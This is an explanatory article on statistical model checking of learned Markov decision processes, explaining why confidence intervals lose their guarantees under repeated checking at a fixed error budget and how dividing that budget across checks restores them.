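# Keeping statistical guarantees valid when a learned model is verified again as data arrive

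## What does a confidence level promise about a model learned from data?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state, partly by choice and partly by chance. Verification tools use such models to compute how likely a system is to reach a goal or a dangerous state. This requires the probability of every possible move, which nobody knows exactly for most real systems. Statistical model checking methods estimate these probabilities from observed behaviour and attach a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, to the final answer.

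A safety guarantee about a controlled system, including one run by an AI, is no better than the model it was checked against, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such guarantees relative to a model of the world. Some of these models are now learned from data gathered while the system runs. For example, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentGuard, a tool that learns an MDP of an AI agent's behaviour online and checks that MDP at runtime.

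### States, actions and reachability

An MDP has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and a function P that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state s and each action a available in s. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′, and the triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid, where the states are the robot's positions. The action "move east" usually takes the robot one square east, but with some probability the navigation fails and the robot ends up to the north.

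A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability. The most important event in verification is reachability, which means that the system eventually enters a given set of target states. The reachability value V(s) is the highest probability of this event, over all policies, when the system starts in state s. If the target states are dangerous, the analyst looks for the policy with the lowest probability instead. Most of the theory concentrates on reachability because, as Brázdil and colleagues point out, many other objectives reduce to some variant of it.

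When P is known, a standard algorithm called value iteration finds V. It starts by assigning 1 to each target state and 0 to every other state. In each round, for each non-target state, it computes the average of the successors' numbers under each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest average. After i rounds, the number at s is the highest probability of reaching the target within i steps, which approaches V(s) from below as i grows.

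### From counts to an interval

When P is unknown, the analyst estimates it by running the system and counting transitions. Suppose the system took action a in state s on n occasions, k of which led to s′. The numbers n and k are the transition counts, and k/n is the natural estimate of P(s, a, s′). This estimate is almost never exactly right, so the analyst puts an interval around it.

The simplest sound interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It runs from k/n − c to k/n + c, cut off at 0 and 1, with half-width

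c = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the error budget, the largest probability allowed for the interval to be wrong. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, illustrate it with a die that may be loaded. After five throws in which a certain face has not come up, and with δ = 0.1, the probability of that face lies between 0 and 0.55. Five throws tell us very little, and the width of the interval reflects this.

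Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.4. An analyst who does not know this tries the action 1,000 times and sees the transition 400 times. With δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(log(40)/2000), or about 0.043, so the interval runs from 0.357 to 0.443. The counts come from a coin-tossing example in Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. Halving the width would take four times as many trials, whereas a much smaller δ would widen the interval comparatively little, because the width depends on δ only through a logarithm.

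Setting δ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent confidence level, which describes how reliably the procedure produces intervals that contain the true probability. That probability is fixed, while the interval varies with the data. If a thousand analysts each ran their own 1,000 trials and computed a Hoeffding interval, we should expect no more than about 50 of the intervals to miss the true value of 0.4. The confidence level does not mean that, given these particular 400 successes, the unknown value lies in the interval with probability 0.95. That claim would need a prior distribution over the unknown value, which Meggendorfer and colleagues decline to assume because they see no way to justify one for a general system.

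A fixed-time confidence interval has this property at one sample size, chosen before anyone sees the data, whatever the true probability is. Several textbook intervals do not meet this requirement. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that the Wald interval and the uncorrected Wilson interval either miss too often in small samples or reach 1 − δ only on average over all possible true values. Hoeffding's interval meets the requirement but is conservative. With a true probability of 0.4 and 1,000 trials, it misses about 0.6 per cent of the time, by a normal approximation, far below the permitted 5 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is narrower, running from about 0.37 to 0.43 on the same counts.

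### From one interval to a whole model

An MDP has many transitions, and the guarantee should cover all of them together. The usual tool is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, even if the errors are dependent. An analyst who needs m intervals therefore computes each with error probability δ/m. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) takes m to be the number of all triples (s, a, s′). An analyst who knows which transitions exist can count only those, and an action with two possible outcomes needs only one interval, since the second probability is one minus the first. Dividing δ this way widens the intervals modestly. With 100 intervals and a total δ of 0.05, each interval gets 0.0005, and its half-width at 1,000 trials grows from 0.043 to about 0.064.

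Replacing the unknown probabilities with these intervals gives an interval MDP, which represents the set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within their intervals and sum to 1 for each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true system.

Robust value iteration then computes the lowest and highest reachability value that the family allows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a game between the agent, who picks actions, and an opponent called nature, who picks probabilities inside the intervals. The algorithm works like ordinary value iteration, except that before taking each average, it finds the permitted distribution that makes that average as low as possible. This is quick for intervals. The algorithm gives every successor its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability in order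 of the successors' current values, lowest first, raising each up to its upper bound until the total reaches 1.

**Example.** A robot's action has three possible outcomes: a ditch with value 0, a slope with value 0.5 and the goal with value 1. The probability intervals are [0.1, 0.3] for the ditch, [0.2, 0.5] for the slope and [0.3, 0.6] for the goal. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, so 0.4 is left to assign. In the worst case, we assign 0.2 of this to the ditch, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.3, and the other 0.2 to the slope, which brings it to 0.4. The goal keeps its lower bound of 0.3, and the average value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.50. In the best case, we start with the goal instead. The probabilities are then 0.6 for the goal, 0.3 for the slope and 0.1 for the ditch, and the average value is 0.75. The action's true average value is between 0.50 and 0.75 as long as the true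 probabilities lie within these intervals.

Repeating the pessimistic calculation over the whole model gives a lower bound on the value, and repeating the optimistic one gives an upper bound. When the target states are dangerous, the worst case is the highest probability of reaching them, so the upper bound is the one that matters for safety. If every interval contains its true probability, the true value must lie between the two bounds. The bounds can therefore be wrong only if at least one interval is wrong, which has probability at most δ. The same reasoning applies to the policy that the calculation produces. Schnitzer and colleagues state that a policy's worst-case value on the learned model is a lower bound, at confidence 1 − δ, on its performance in the real system.

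Narrow intervals on the transition probabilities can still give a wide interval on the value. Suppose an action leads to permanent success with probability 0.01, to permanent failure with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves the system in the same state. If the action is repeated until it succeeds or fails, the probability of eventual success is 0.5. But if the analyst knows each of the two small probabilities only to within 0.005, this value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. This is one reason it is hard to predict how much data a verification will need.

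The guarantee also depends on three conditions, whatever the value of δ. The analyst must be able to see which state the system is in, the trials of each action must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and something must be known about which transitions exist. Kueffner and colleagues assume a known list of successors for each action. They also treat a variant in which the analyst knows only a positive lower bound on the probability of any existing transition. If neither is known, they point out, no finite amount of data can rule out a transition of tiny probability that has not yet occurred, and one such transition can change the reachability value from 0 to 1.

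### Sampling until the answer is good enough

In practice, verification usually involves repeated calculation. Kueffner and colleagues describe the prevalent method as a loop with three steps. The tool samples the system and updates the counts, infers a confidence interval for each transition, and solves the resulting interval MDP to obtain a lower bound a and an upper bound b on the value. If b − a is smaller than the user's chosen precision ε, the loop ends. Otherwise, the tool gathers more data and repeats the steps.

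The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) answer, meaning one that is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies this kind of guarantee to monitoring AI agents built on large language models. Its monitor learns a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) from the agent's recorded behaviour, with a stated ε and δ.

The smallest example uses only the transition with probability 0.4. Success leads to the target and failure to a dead end, so the reachability value is also 0.4. With ε set to 0.1, the loop continues after 500 trials because the Hoeffding interval is about 0.12 wide, which is wider than ε. After 1,000 trials the interval is about 0.086 wide, and the loop ends. Most published versions of the loop use the full δ in every round, which Kueffner and colleagues show is unsound in general.

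Such a loop ends at a stopping time, the term in probability theory for a stopping point that may depend on the data seen so far but not on later data. "Stop as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.35" defines a stopping time because the analyst can tell at every trial whether the condition holds. "Stop at the trial where the estimate is highest in the whole run" does not, because the analyst cannot identify that trial without seeing the rest of the run.

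A sample size fixed in advance is also a stopping time, though a trivial one, and some rules that look adaptive in fact fix the sample size in advance. For example, the width of a single Hoeffding interval depends only on n (unless the cut-off at 0 or 1 shortens it), so the analyst can work out before the first trial when it will fall below 0.1. If the rule instead uses the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval, which also depends on k, or the location of an interval, the outcomes of the trials help to decide which interval the analyst reports. The same is generally true for a model with many transitions, because the bounds on the value depend on all the counts, and the number of visits to a state depends on where earlier steps led.

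A confidence level can then mean two things. Let p be the true probability of a transition, and let Iₙ be the interval computed from its first n trials.

- **Fixed-time statement:** for each n, Iₙ contains p with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **All-times statement:** with probability at least 1 − δ, Iₙ contains p for all n.

Hoeffding's inequality, applied with the same δ at every n, gives the fixed-time statement, which is weaker than the all-times statement. Suppose again that a thousand analysts each add trials one at a time and recompute the interval after each trial, with δ = 0.05. Under the fixed-time statement, we expect at most 50 of them to have a wrong interval after 100 trials and at most 50 after 200, but these may be different people, so over a long enough run all thousand might be wrong at some point. Under the all-times statement, we expect at most 50 ever to have a wrong interval,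 however long they continue and whenever each decides to stop.

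## Why does checking again at the same δ break the promise?

Repeated checking can break a guarantee even when each check is valid on its own. Suppose a robot's action fails with a probability of 0.1, unknown to the analyst. The analyst computes a Clopper–Pearson interval with δ = 0.05 after each trial of the action and stops as soon as the interval is narrower than 0.1.

The Clopper–Pearson interval splits δ evenly between its two ends. At any sample size fixed in advance, it therefore lies entirely below the true probability at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Errors on this side are the dangerous ones here, because they understate the risk of failure. Under the analyst's stopping rule, two kinds of run end in such an error:

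- **No failures in the first 36 trials.** The interval then runs from 0 to 0.097, and the analyst stops. This happens with probability 0.9³⁶, or 2.25 per cent.
- **One failure in the first 36 trials and none in the next 18.** After 54 trials the interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.0989, and the analyst stops. This happens with probability 36 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵³, or 1.35 per cent.

The total is 3.6 per cent, above the permitted 2.5 per cent. Yet either sample size stays within that limit if the analyst fixes it in advance. The interval falls below the truth 2.25 per cent of the time with 36 trials and 2.4 per cent of the time with 54. The extra errors come from runs with no failures in the first 36 trials that would have had two or more in the next 18. More data would have corrected almost all of these intervals, but the analyst has already stopped and reported them.

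The stopping rule therefore selects which interval is reported. The fixed-time guarantee limits how often the interval after 36 trials is wrong among all runs, but not among the runs that stop at trial 36. In this example, every run that stops there reports a wrong interval. Kueffner and colleagues find this flaw in several published proofs, which assume that the probability of an error, given that the loop has stopped, equals the probability of an error at a fixed sample size.

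Frey studied stopping rules of this kind in *Fixed-Width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Proportion* (2010). Kueffner and colleagues report that the Clopper–Pearson loop is unsound for certain parameters, as shown by weighting the chance of an error at each stopping point by the chance of stopping there. Clopper–Pearson is a sound fixed-time interval, and the problem is easily written as a small MDP, so Frey's result is a counterexample to any proof that relies only on the soundness of each separate interval.

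The promise breaks because the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the estimate. With δ = 0.05, getting the width below 0.1 takes about 400 trials if the estimate is near 0.5, about 340 if it is near 0.3, and only about 160 near 0.1. Runs whose estimates are misleadingly close to 0 or 1 therefore tend to stop early.

### How quickly does the error grow?

Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine, where researchers wanted to test a treatment's effect while a trial was still running. A significance test at the 5 per cent level rejects a proposed value when the matching 95 per cent interval excludes it. The chance of rejecting the true value at least once in a series of tests is therefore the chance that at least one of the matching intervals misses it.

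Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this chance for binomial, normal and exponential observations in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). It rises from the second test onwards. The figures below are for normal observations and equally spaced tests at the 5 per cent level.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one error | Chance if every test used separate data |
|---|---|---|
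| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 32% | 92.3% |

The chance of at least one wrong interval grows more slowly than it would with separate data because successive tests share most of their observations. If a thousand analysts each compute a 95 per cent interval after 100 trials and again after 200, about 50 have a wrong interval each time. About 17 are wrong both times, so about 83 are wrong at least once.

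Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, credit McPherson with explaining the problem to clinicians in a two-page note. The note gave an error rate of nearly 20 per cent for ten tests. Simulations agree with the calculations. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* describes a simulation with a first test after 10 observations and four more tests at intervals of 10 observations. The error rate rose to 14.3 per cent, close to the 14.2 per cent in the table.

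The same figures apply to a verification loop that compares its result with a threshold. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability above 0.4, and the true probability is exactly 0.4. A tool declares success once the lower end of a 95 per cent interval exceeds 0.4. With one check, the tool wrongly declares success about 2.5 per cent of the time. With ten equally spaced checks, it does so almost 10 per cent of the time. This is about half the figure in the table, because only overestimates lead to a false declaration.

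Counts of several possible outcomes, such as the successor counts in an MDP, raise the same problem. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, describe a routine check in online experiments that compares the number of users in each group with the intended proportions. The usual chi-squared test keeps its stated error rate only if the experimenter runs it once. Experimenters therefore tend to wait until they have all the data, by which time a software bug may have ruined an expensive experiment.

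### What if the checks never end?

If the tests continue for ever, the chance of at least one error reaches 100 per cent. Each time the number of trials grows a hundredfold, the old trials make up only 1 per cent of the data, so the new estimate is almost independent of the old one and has a fresh chance of being far from the truth. If that chance is about the same every time, an error must eventually occur.

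The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin published in 1924, gives the exact size of these fluctuations. After n trials, the estimate k/n typically differs from the true probability p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). Over an endless run, however, the largest differences follow a slightly wider envelope:

√(2p(1 − p) log log n / n).

With probability one, the difference between k/n and p comes arbitrarily close to the envelope of √(2 log log n) standard errors infinitely often, and it eventually stays below any fixed multiple of it greater than one. Measured in standard errors, the envelope grows without limit but extremely slowly, from about 2.3 at a million trials to about 2.6 at a trillion.

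A fixed-time interval has no such growing factor. Kueffner and colleagues turn this difference into a general result.

**Lemma 1.** Suppose a fixed-time confidence interval always contains the estimate k/n, and its maximum width is of order √(log(1/δ)/n) for small δ and large n. If an analyst uses the same sufficiently small δ at every sample size, then for some true probability p, the chance that all the intervals contain p is zero.

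The proof takes p = 1/2 and has three steps:

1. If the interval after n trials contains p, then it contains both p and k/n. The distance between them is therefore at most the interval's width, which is at most C√(log(1/δ)/n) for some constant C.
2. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the distance between k/n and p infinitely often exceeds 0.9 × √(log log n/(2n)), with probability one.
3. The quantity log log n grows without limit, whereas C and log(1/δ) stay fixed. The distance in step 2 therefore eventually exceeds the limit in step 1, and whenever this happens, the interval misses p.

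The same argument works for any p strictly between 0 and 1, with a different constant in step 2, so the all-times statement fails completely.

Lemma 1 covers the Hoeffding, Clopper–Pearson and empirical Bernstein intervals, the last of which uses the observed variance. Designing a narrower fixed-time interval cannot avoid the problem, because Kueffner and colleagues also prove that the greatest width of a sound interval cannot be of smaller order than √(log(1/δ)/n). Suppose a sound interval were never wider than w. It could never contain both 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w, so it could be used to tell apart two coins with these probabilities of heads, with an error probability of at most δ for each coin. Distinguishing the coins this reliably takes a number of tosses at least proportional to log(1/δ)/w², so with n tosses, w must be at least proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n).

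A tool reports a wrong answer only if it stops when its interval is wrong, and Lemma 1 alone does not imply that it will. Stopping at the first interval that misses p would guarantee a wrong answer, but nobody can follow that rule without knowing p. A threshold rule can have a similar effect by accident when the threshold equals p.

Lemma 1 implies that some stopping rule makes the guarantee fail. Whether the rule in a given tool makes it fail depends on the rule, the interval and the model. If users may stop for any reason, a single rule that makes the guarantee fail is enough to rule it out. Kueffner and colleagues prove that intervals are valid at every stopping time exactly when they satisfy the all-times statement.

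### A width rule that always fails

In a second example, Kueffner and colleagues show that even an ordinary rule based on width can fail with certainty. In their two-step MDP, action a leads from the initial state to a middle state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. Action b always leads from the middle state to the target, so the reachability value is p.

The tool treats the success probabilities of both actions as unknown and computes a Hoeffding interval for each, with half of δ for each interval. It samples as follows:

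1. The tool tries action a again and again. Let [L, U] be the current interval for its success probability.
2. The tool tries action b at most twice, and otherwise resets the system on reaching the middle state. With δ = 0.05, two trials are too few to rule out any probability, so the interval for b remains [0, 1].
3. The tool multiplies the lower ends together and the upper ends together. This gives the value interval [0 × L, 1 × U], which is [0, U] and has width U.

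Now suppose the user's chosen precision ε equals p. The loop stops as soon as the width U is below ε, so the interval [0, U] does not contain p when it stops. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U falls below p at some point with probability one, so the loop is certain to stop with a wrong interval.

The example depends on the unlucky coincidence that ε equals p, which the user cannot know. If ε is larger than p, the loop can stop while U is still above p, and the answer is then correct. If ε is smaller than p, any interval the loop returns is wrong, but the loop may never return one. The sampling strategy is also poor, because a sensible tool would try b more often once a's interval had become narrow.

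One could also object that a tool that knows the possible successors can see that b has only one, so its probability must be 1. Kueffner and colleagues anticipate this and suggest giving b a small chance of failure, much smaller than ε, which makes the example less simple. Either version of the MDP refutes the general argument that sound intervals plus a width rule give a sound answer, but neither shows that a well-designed tool would often be wrong on a realistic model.

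### When is reuse harmless?

Checking repeatedly at the same δ does no harm if the outcomes do not affect when the analyst stops. The clearest case is the single Hoeffding interval, whose width depends only on the number of trials. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the loop stops at trial 738 regardless of the outcomes, as long as the interval does not reach 0 or 1.

Checking several properties on the same data is also harmless, provided the analyst does not use the results to decide when to stop. If all the transition intervals are correct, the bounds on every property are correct too, so the analyst does not need to divide δ between the properties. Another safe procedure is to use the loop only for planning. Once it has stopped, the analyst sets its data aside, chooses a new sample size and computes the final intervals from fresh trials alone. The old outcomes cannot bias the new ones, but the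 analyst has to collect two sets of data.

A loop on a whole MDP rarely falls into these categories, even with Hoeffding intervals. Consider two actions in a row that must both succeed, with estimated success probabilities x and y and interval half-widths c and d. If neither interval reaches 0 or 1, the value interval runs from (x − c)(y − d) to (x + c)(y + d), so its width is

2(xd + yc).

Although c and d depend only on the numbers of trials, the value interval is also narrower when the estimates x and y are lower. If both actions have the same number of trials and both estimates are 10 per cent too low, the loop reaches its target width with about 19 per cent fewer trials. Runs that underestimate the value therefore tend to stop sooner, and if the target states are dangerous, those runs underestimate the danger.

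The number of trials of each action can also depend on the data, but this is not always a problem. For example, if an analyst runs the two-step system a fixed number of times, the second action gets as many trials as the first has successes. This number is random, but it does not depend on the outcomes of the second action, so the fixed-time guarantee for that action still holds.

The problem arises when an action's own outcomes affect how often the tool tries it again. Many tools reduce the data they need by favouring the action with the highest current upper bound. Suppose the best action has an unlucky start and its whole interval falls below the true probability. The tool may then switch to another action, leaving the wrong interval in place. If the action has a lucky start instead, the tool keeps trying it and the estimate improves. The tool therefore tends to correct overestimates and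 keep underestimates.

### Which published methods are affected?

Kueffner and colleagues name six works that reuse the whole of δ in every round, and conclude that this invalidates their proofs of correctness:

- Weininger and colleagues (2021), on games that model the tracking of information flow
- Agarwal and colleagues (2022), on long-run average reward in discrete and continuous time
- Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*
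- Baier and colleagues (2023), on finding strategies under limited sampling access
- Badings and colleagues (2023), on robust control of systems with non-Gaussian noise
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), on learning policies for objectives in temporal logic

A method that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019 is an exception, because it divides δ among the rounds.

The loop of Suilen and colleagues shows how the gap arises. When it stops depends on the worst-case performance of the current robust policy, not on the width of an interval. The loop can stop automatically when that performance passes a threshold set by the user. If there is no threshold, the user decides when to stop. Until then, each round of sampling favours actions that look promising under optimistic assumptions.

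For the version with Hoeffding intervals, Suilen and colleagues state that the true MDP lies within the learned interval MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is their error budget. (Their main method uses a Bayesian rule, with a different kind of guarantee.) They describe the proof as a direct application of Hoeffding's inequality. This is a fixed-time argument, so it can justify the statement only for a sample size chosen in advance. It does not justify the statement for the model the user receives, because the loop stops when that model's performance passes a threshold.

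The 2022 text also contains an unrelated problem. To cover all transitions at once, its formula divides the half-width of each interval by the number of transitions, but the union bound requires dividing the error budget instead. With 100 transitions, 1,000 trials of each action and an error budget of 0.05, the formula gives a half-width of about 0.0004 instead of 0.064. Intervals this narrow would not be valid even for a single check. The formula may only contain a notation error, since Suilen and colleagues present the result as standard.

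### Why is it hard to find a failure with Hoeffding intervals?

Kueffner and colleagues criticize the proofs, but they found no case in which the existing implementations with Hoeffding intervals reliably fail. They attribute this to the Hoeffding bound being extremely conservative.

Some arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. For p = 1/2, the envelope from the law of the iterated logarithm is √(log log n/(2n)), and the Hoeffding half-width is √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The two are equal when log log n = log(2/δ), or in other words when

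n = e^(2/δ).

With δ = 0.05, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ trials. A simulator running a million trials per second would take about 7,500 years to reach that number. In a model with 100 intervals, each with an error budget of 0.0005, the number rises to e⁴⁰⁰⁰. The certain failure in the two-step example therefore does not matter in practice if the tool uses Hoeffding intervals.

However, the envelope describes only the long run, and individual estimates can cross the Hoeffding boundary much earlier. With p = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 2.7 standard errors at every sample size. By a normal approximation, a single check misses the true value about 0.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten equally spaced checks misses it about 3 per cent of the time, which is still below the permitted 5 per cent. But if the analyst checks after every trial from the 100th to the 10,000th,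 the chance of at least one miss is roughly 10 per cent, so the all-times statement can fail at ordinary sample sizes.

Even then, the reported value may be correct. It can be wrong only if the loop stops while the interval is wrong, and slack in the other transition intervals may still keep the true value between the reported bounds. The margin is also much larger for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the half-width is nearly 14 standard errors, so a miss is extremely unlikely however often the analyst checks. It is therefore plausible that many published tools have rarely given a wrong interval, even though their proofs do not show this.

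This protection comes entirely from intervals that are wider than necessary, which also make the tools slow. A developer who wants to use less data might switch to the narrower Clopper–Pearson interval. With p = 1/2, large samples and ten equally spaced checks at δ = 0.05, this would raise the chance of at least one wrong interval from about 3 per cent to almost 20 per cent.

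## Can the error budget be divided among the checks?

The simplest remedy is to give each check only a part of δ. Before seeing any data, the analyst lists the sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃, … at which the tool will check. Kueffner and colleagues call this list a grid. The analyst also chooses a spending function h, which gives check i the share δ/h(i). The shares must add up to at most δ, so 1/h(1) + 1/h(2) + … ≤ 1. Each check then computes an ordinary fixed-time interval, such as Hoeffding's, with its share as the error probability.

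All the intervals are then correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes three lines:

1. The interval at check i is wrong with probability at most δ/h(i), because the analyst fixed nᵢ in advance.
2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most δ/h(1) + δ/h(2) + ….
3. This sum is at most δ.

The argument works for any sound fixed-time interval, even though later checks reuse earlier data. The analyst can stop after any check, for any reason, because all the intervals are correct at once. For the same reason, the tool can report the overlap of all the intervals so far, which is never wider than the latest one. But it cannot add a check at a sample size outside the grid.

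### A planned number of checks

An analyst who plans K checks can give each one an error probability of δ/K. With δ = 0.05 and ten checks, each interval has an error probability of 0.005. For the repeated tests that Armitage and colleagues studied, this lowers the chance of at least one error from 19.3 per cent to below 5 per cent.

Dividing a 5 per cent error budget equally among ten tests, as the union bound suggests, brings the chance of at least one error well below 5 per cent. With normal observations and equally spaced tests, each test could use an error probability of about 0.0106, and the chance of at least one error would still be 5 per cent. The union bound gives each test only 0.005 because it does not account for the overlap between the tests' data.

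The shares need not be equal. An analyst who expects to stop at the last of ten checks could give that check 0.032 and the other nine 0.002 each. The plan must include every check whose result could affect the decision to stop, even one that the tool runs only to display its progress.

An analyst who uses up δ on ten checks has nothing left for an eleventh, even if the tenth interval is still too wide. To guard against this, the analyst can give the ten checks 0.004 each and keep 0.01 for later ones. But if the loop stops early, the unused shares are wasted.

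### An unlimited number of checks

A loop that runs until the answer is precise enough has no planned last check, so its shares must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Shares proportional to 1/i shrink too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. For shares proportional to 1/i², the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so check i can have the share 6δ/(π²i²). The share can also halve each time, which gives check i the share δ/2ⁱ. The table compares these schedules with ten equal shares, for δ = 0.05.

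| Check | Ten equal shares | Shares falling as 1/i² | Halving shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0304 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0076 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00030 | 0.000049 |
| 20 | none | 0.000076 | 0.000000048 |

At the tenth check, the 1/i² schedule allots about a sixteenth of the equal share, and halving allots about a hundredth. Halving allots slightly more than the 1/i² schedule from the second check to the fifth, so it can suit a loop that will almost certainly stop by then. From the sixth check onwards, it allots less.

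As with any change in δ, the logarithm in the width softens the effect on the intervals. Under the 1/i² schedule, the logarithm of 1/share is about 8.1 at the tenth check and 12.7 at the hundredth. Under halving, it is about 9.9 at the tenth check but 72 at the hundredth, because every further check adds log 2. Kueffner and colleagues prove that on any grid, shares that fall by a constant factor eventually give maximal widths at least as large as shares that fall as a power of i. (The maximal width is the greatest width that any data could produce at a given sample size.)

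### How far apart should the checks be?

The spacing of the checks matters as much as the schedule. In Theorem 2, Kueffner and colleagues derive how fast the maximal width shrinks for each combination of spacing and schedule. The table gives these rates, up to constant factors, for intervals such as Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson. In the table, n is the number of trials at the check, and b is a constant the analyst chooses.

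| Grid | Shares falling as 1/i² | Halving shares |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced: n = b × i | √((2 log(n/b) + log(1/δ))/n) | √(((n/b) log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) |
| Exponentially spaced: n = b × 2ⁱ | √((2 log log₂(n/b) + log(1/δ))/n) | √((log(n/b) + log(1/δ))/n) |

All four rates come from the maximal width of a fixed-time interval with error probability δ/h(i), which is of order √((log h(i) + log(1/δ))/n). On the even grid, i equals n/b, and on the doubling grid it equals log₂(n/b). Substituting these values into log h(i) gives the first term in each numerator. This term comes from checking repeatedly, and a single planned check would have only log(1/δ) in the numerator.

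In three of the four cases, this term grows much more slowly than n, so the intervals shrink towards zero. The exception is halving on an even grid, where the term grows in proportion to n. Each new check then adds b trials to the data and log 2 to the numerator, and the two effects cancel out. For Hoeffding's interval, the half-width at check i is

√((i log 2 + log(2/δ))/(2bi)),

which falls towards √(log 2/(2b)) but never reaches it. With 100 trials between checks, this limit is about 0.059. Before any cut-off at 0 or 1, every interval is therefore wider than 0.118, and a user who asks for a width of 0.1 may wait for ever.

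This is an instance of Corollary 1 of Kueffner and colleagues, under which the maximal widths do not converge to zero if the checks are evenly spaced and the shares fall by a constant factor. A factor closer to 1 or a larger b lowers the limit but keeps it above zero. Gradually increasing the spacing lets the width converge to zero, but convergence can be slow. If the checks come after b × i² trials and the shares halve each time, the width eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many trials instead of four.

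Of the four combinations, doubling with 1/i² shares has the best rate, because log log n hardly grows. Its drawback is the long gaps between checks. Suppose the tool checks after 100 trials, 200, 400 and so on, and the interval after 102,400 trials is slightly too wide. A few more trials might be enough, but the tool cannot compute a new valid interval until trial 204,800. The old interval remains valid until then but does not narrow.

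Multiplying the sample size by 1.1 between checks, instead of 2, limits each gap to about 10 per cent of the data collected so far, but reaching the same sample size then takes about seven times as many checks. Under the 1/i² schedule, the extra checks add about 4 to the numerator, while log(1/δ) is about 3 when δ = 0.05. The analyst has to weigh more frequent updates against slightly wider intervals.

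The gaps disappear if the tool checks after every trial, which is the even grid with b = 1. With 1/i² shares, the intervals then satisfy the all-times statement, although the log n term in their width grows faster than the best possible rate, log log n. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this schedule for experiments that test an explanation of how a neural network works by altering its internal activations. Each experiment gives a score between 0 and 1, and researchers often watch the average as the scores come in. After n scores, Asiaee puts a Hoeffding interval around the average with error probability 6δ/(π²n²). The researcher can stop as soon as the interval supports the claim.

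### A verification method with halving shares

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) applies the halving schedule to whole models. (A stochastic game is an MDP in which two players with opposite aims choose the actions.) Its algorithm repeats the usual loop of sampling, inferring and solving, but infers only a lower bound on each transition probability. The algorithm allots δ/2ⁱ to round i and divides it equally among the possible transitions found so far.

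This division can make the shares very small. The basic version of the tool is given only a lower bound p_min on the probability of any existing transition, so it must allow for up to 1/p_min successors per action. Suppose δ is 0.05, p_min is 0.1 and the tool has found 60 state-action pairs by the third round. The tool divides that round's share of 0.00625 among 600 possible transitions, so each gets about 0.00001.

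Ashok and colleagues state that the user can interrupt the algorithm at any time and have a correct interval with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the rounds are. But the length of the rounds affects the interval's precision. They prove only that some sequence of lengths leads to any desired precision, and the sequence in their proof needs too many simulations to be feasible.

The experiments combined an even grid, with 10,000 simulations in every round, and halving shares, the combination that is a problem according to Corollary 1. In the limit, the half-width is only about 0.006 for an action that the tool tries once per simulation, but about 0.059 for an action that it tries in one simulation out of a hundred. The intervals therefore stay widest for rarely visited parts of a model.

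Kueffner and colleagues found a bug in the original code. It did not distribute the confidence properly, so the schedule's guarantee did not apply to the code. They do not say how large the effect was. For their own comparison, they reimplemented the method with the bug fixed and with rounds that double in length, which avoids the limit.

### What if the number of trials is random?

Even when δ is divided among rounds, Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply, because a round fixes the number of simulations but the number of trials of each action still depends on the data. The union bound over rounds does not solve this problem, although the slack in the Hoeffding intervals probably makes it harmless in practice. The problem gets worse if the length of a round also depends on the data observed so far, an extension that Ashok and colleagues suggest for future work.

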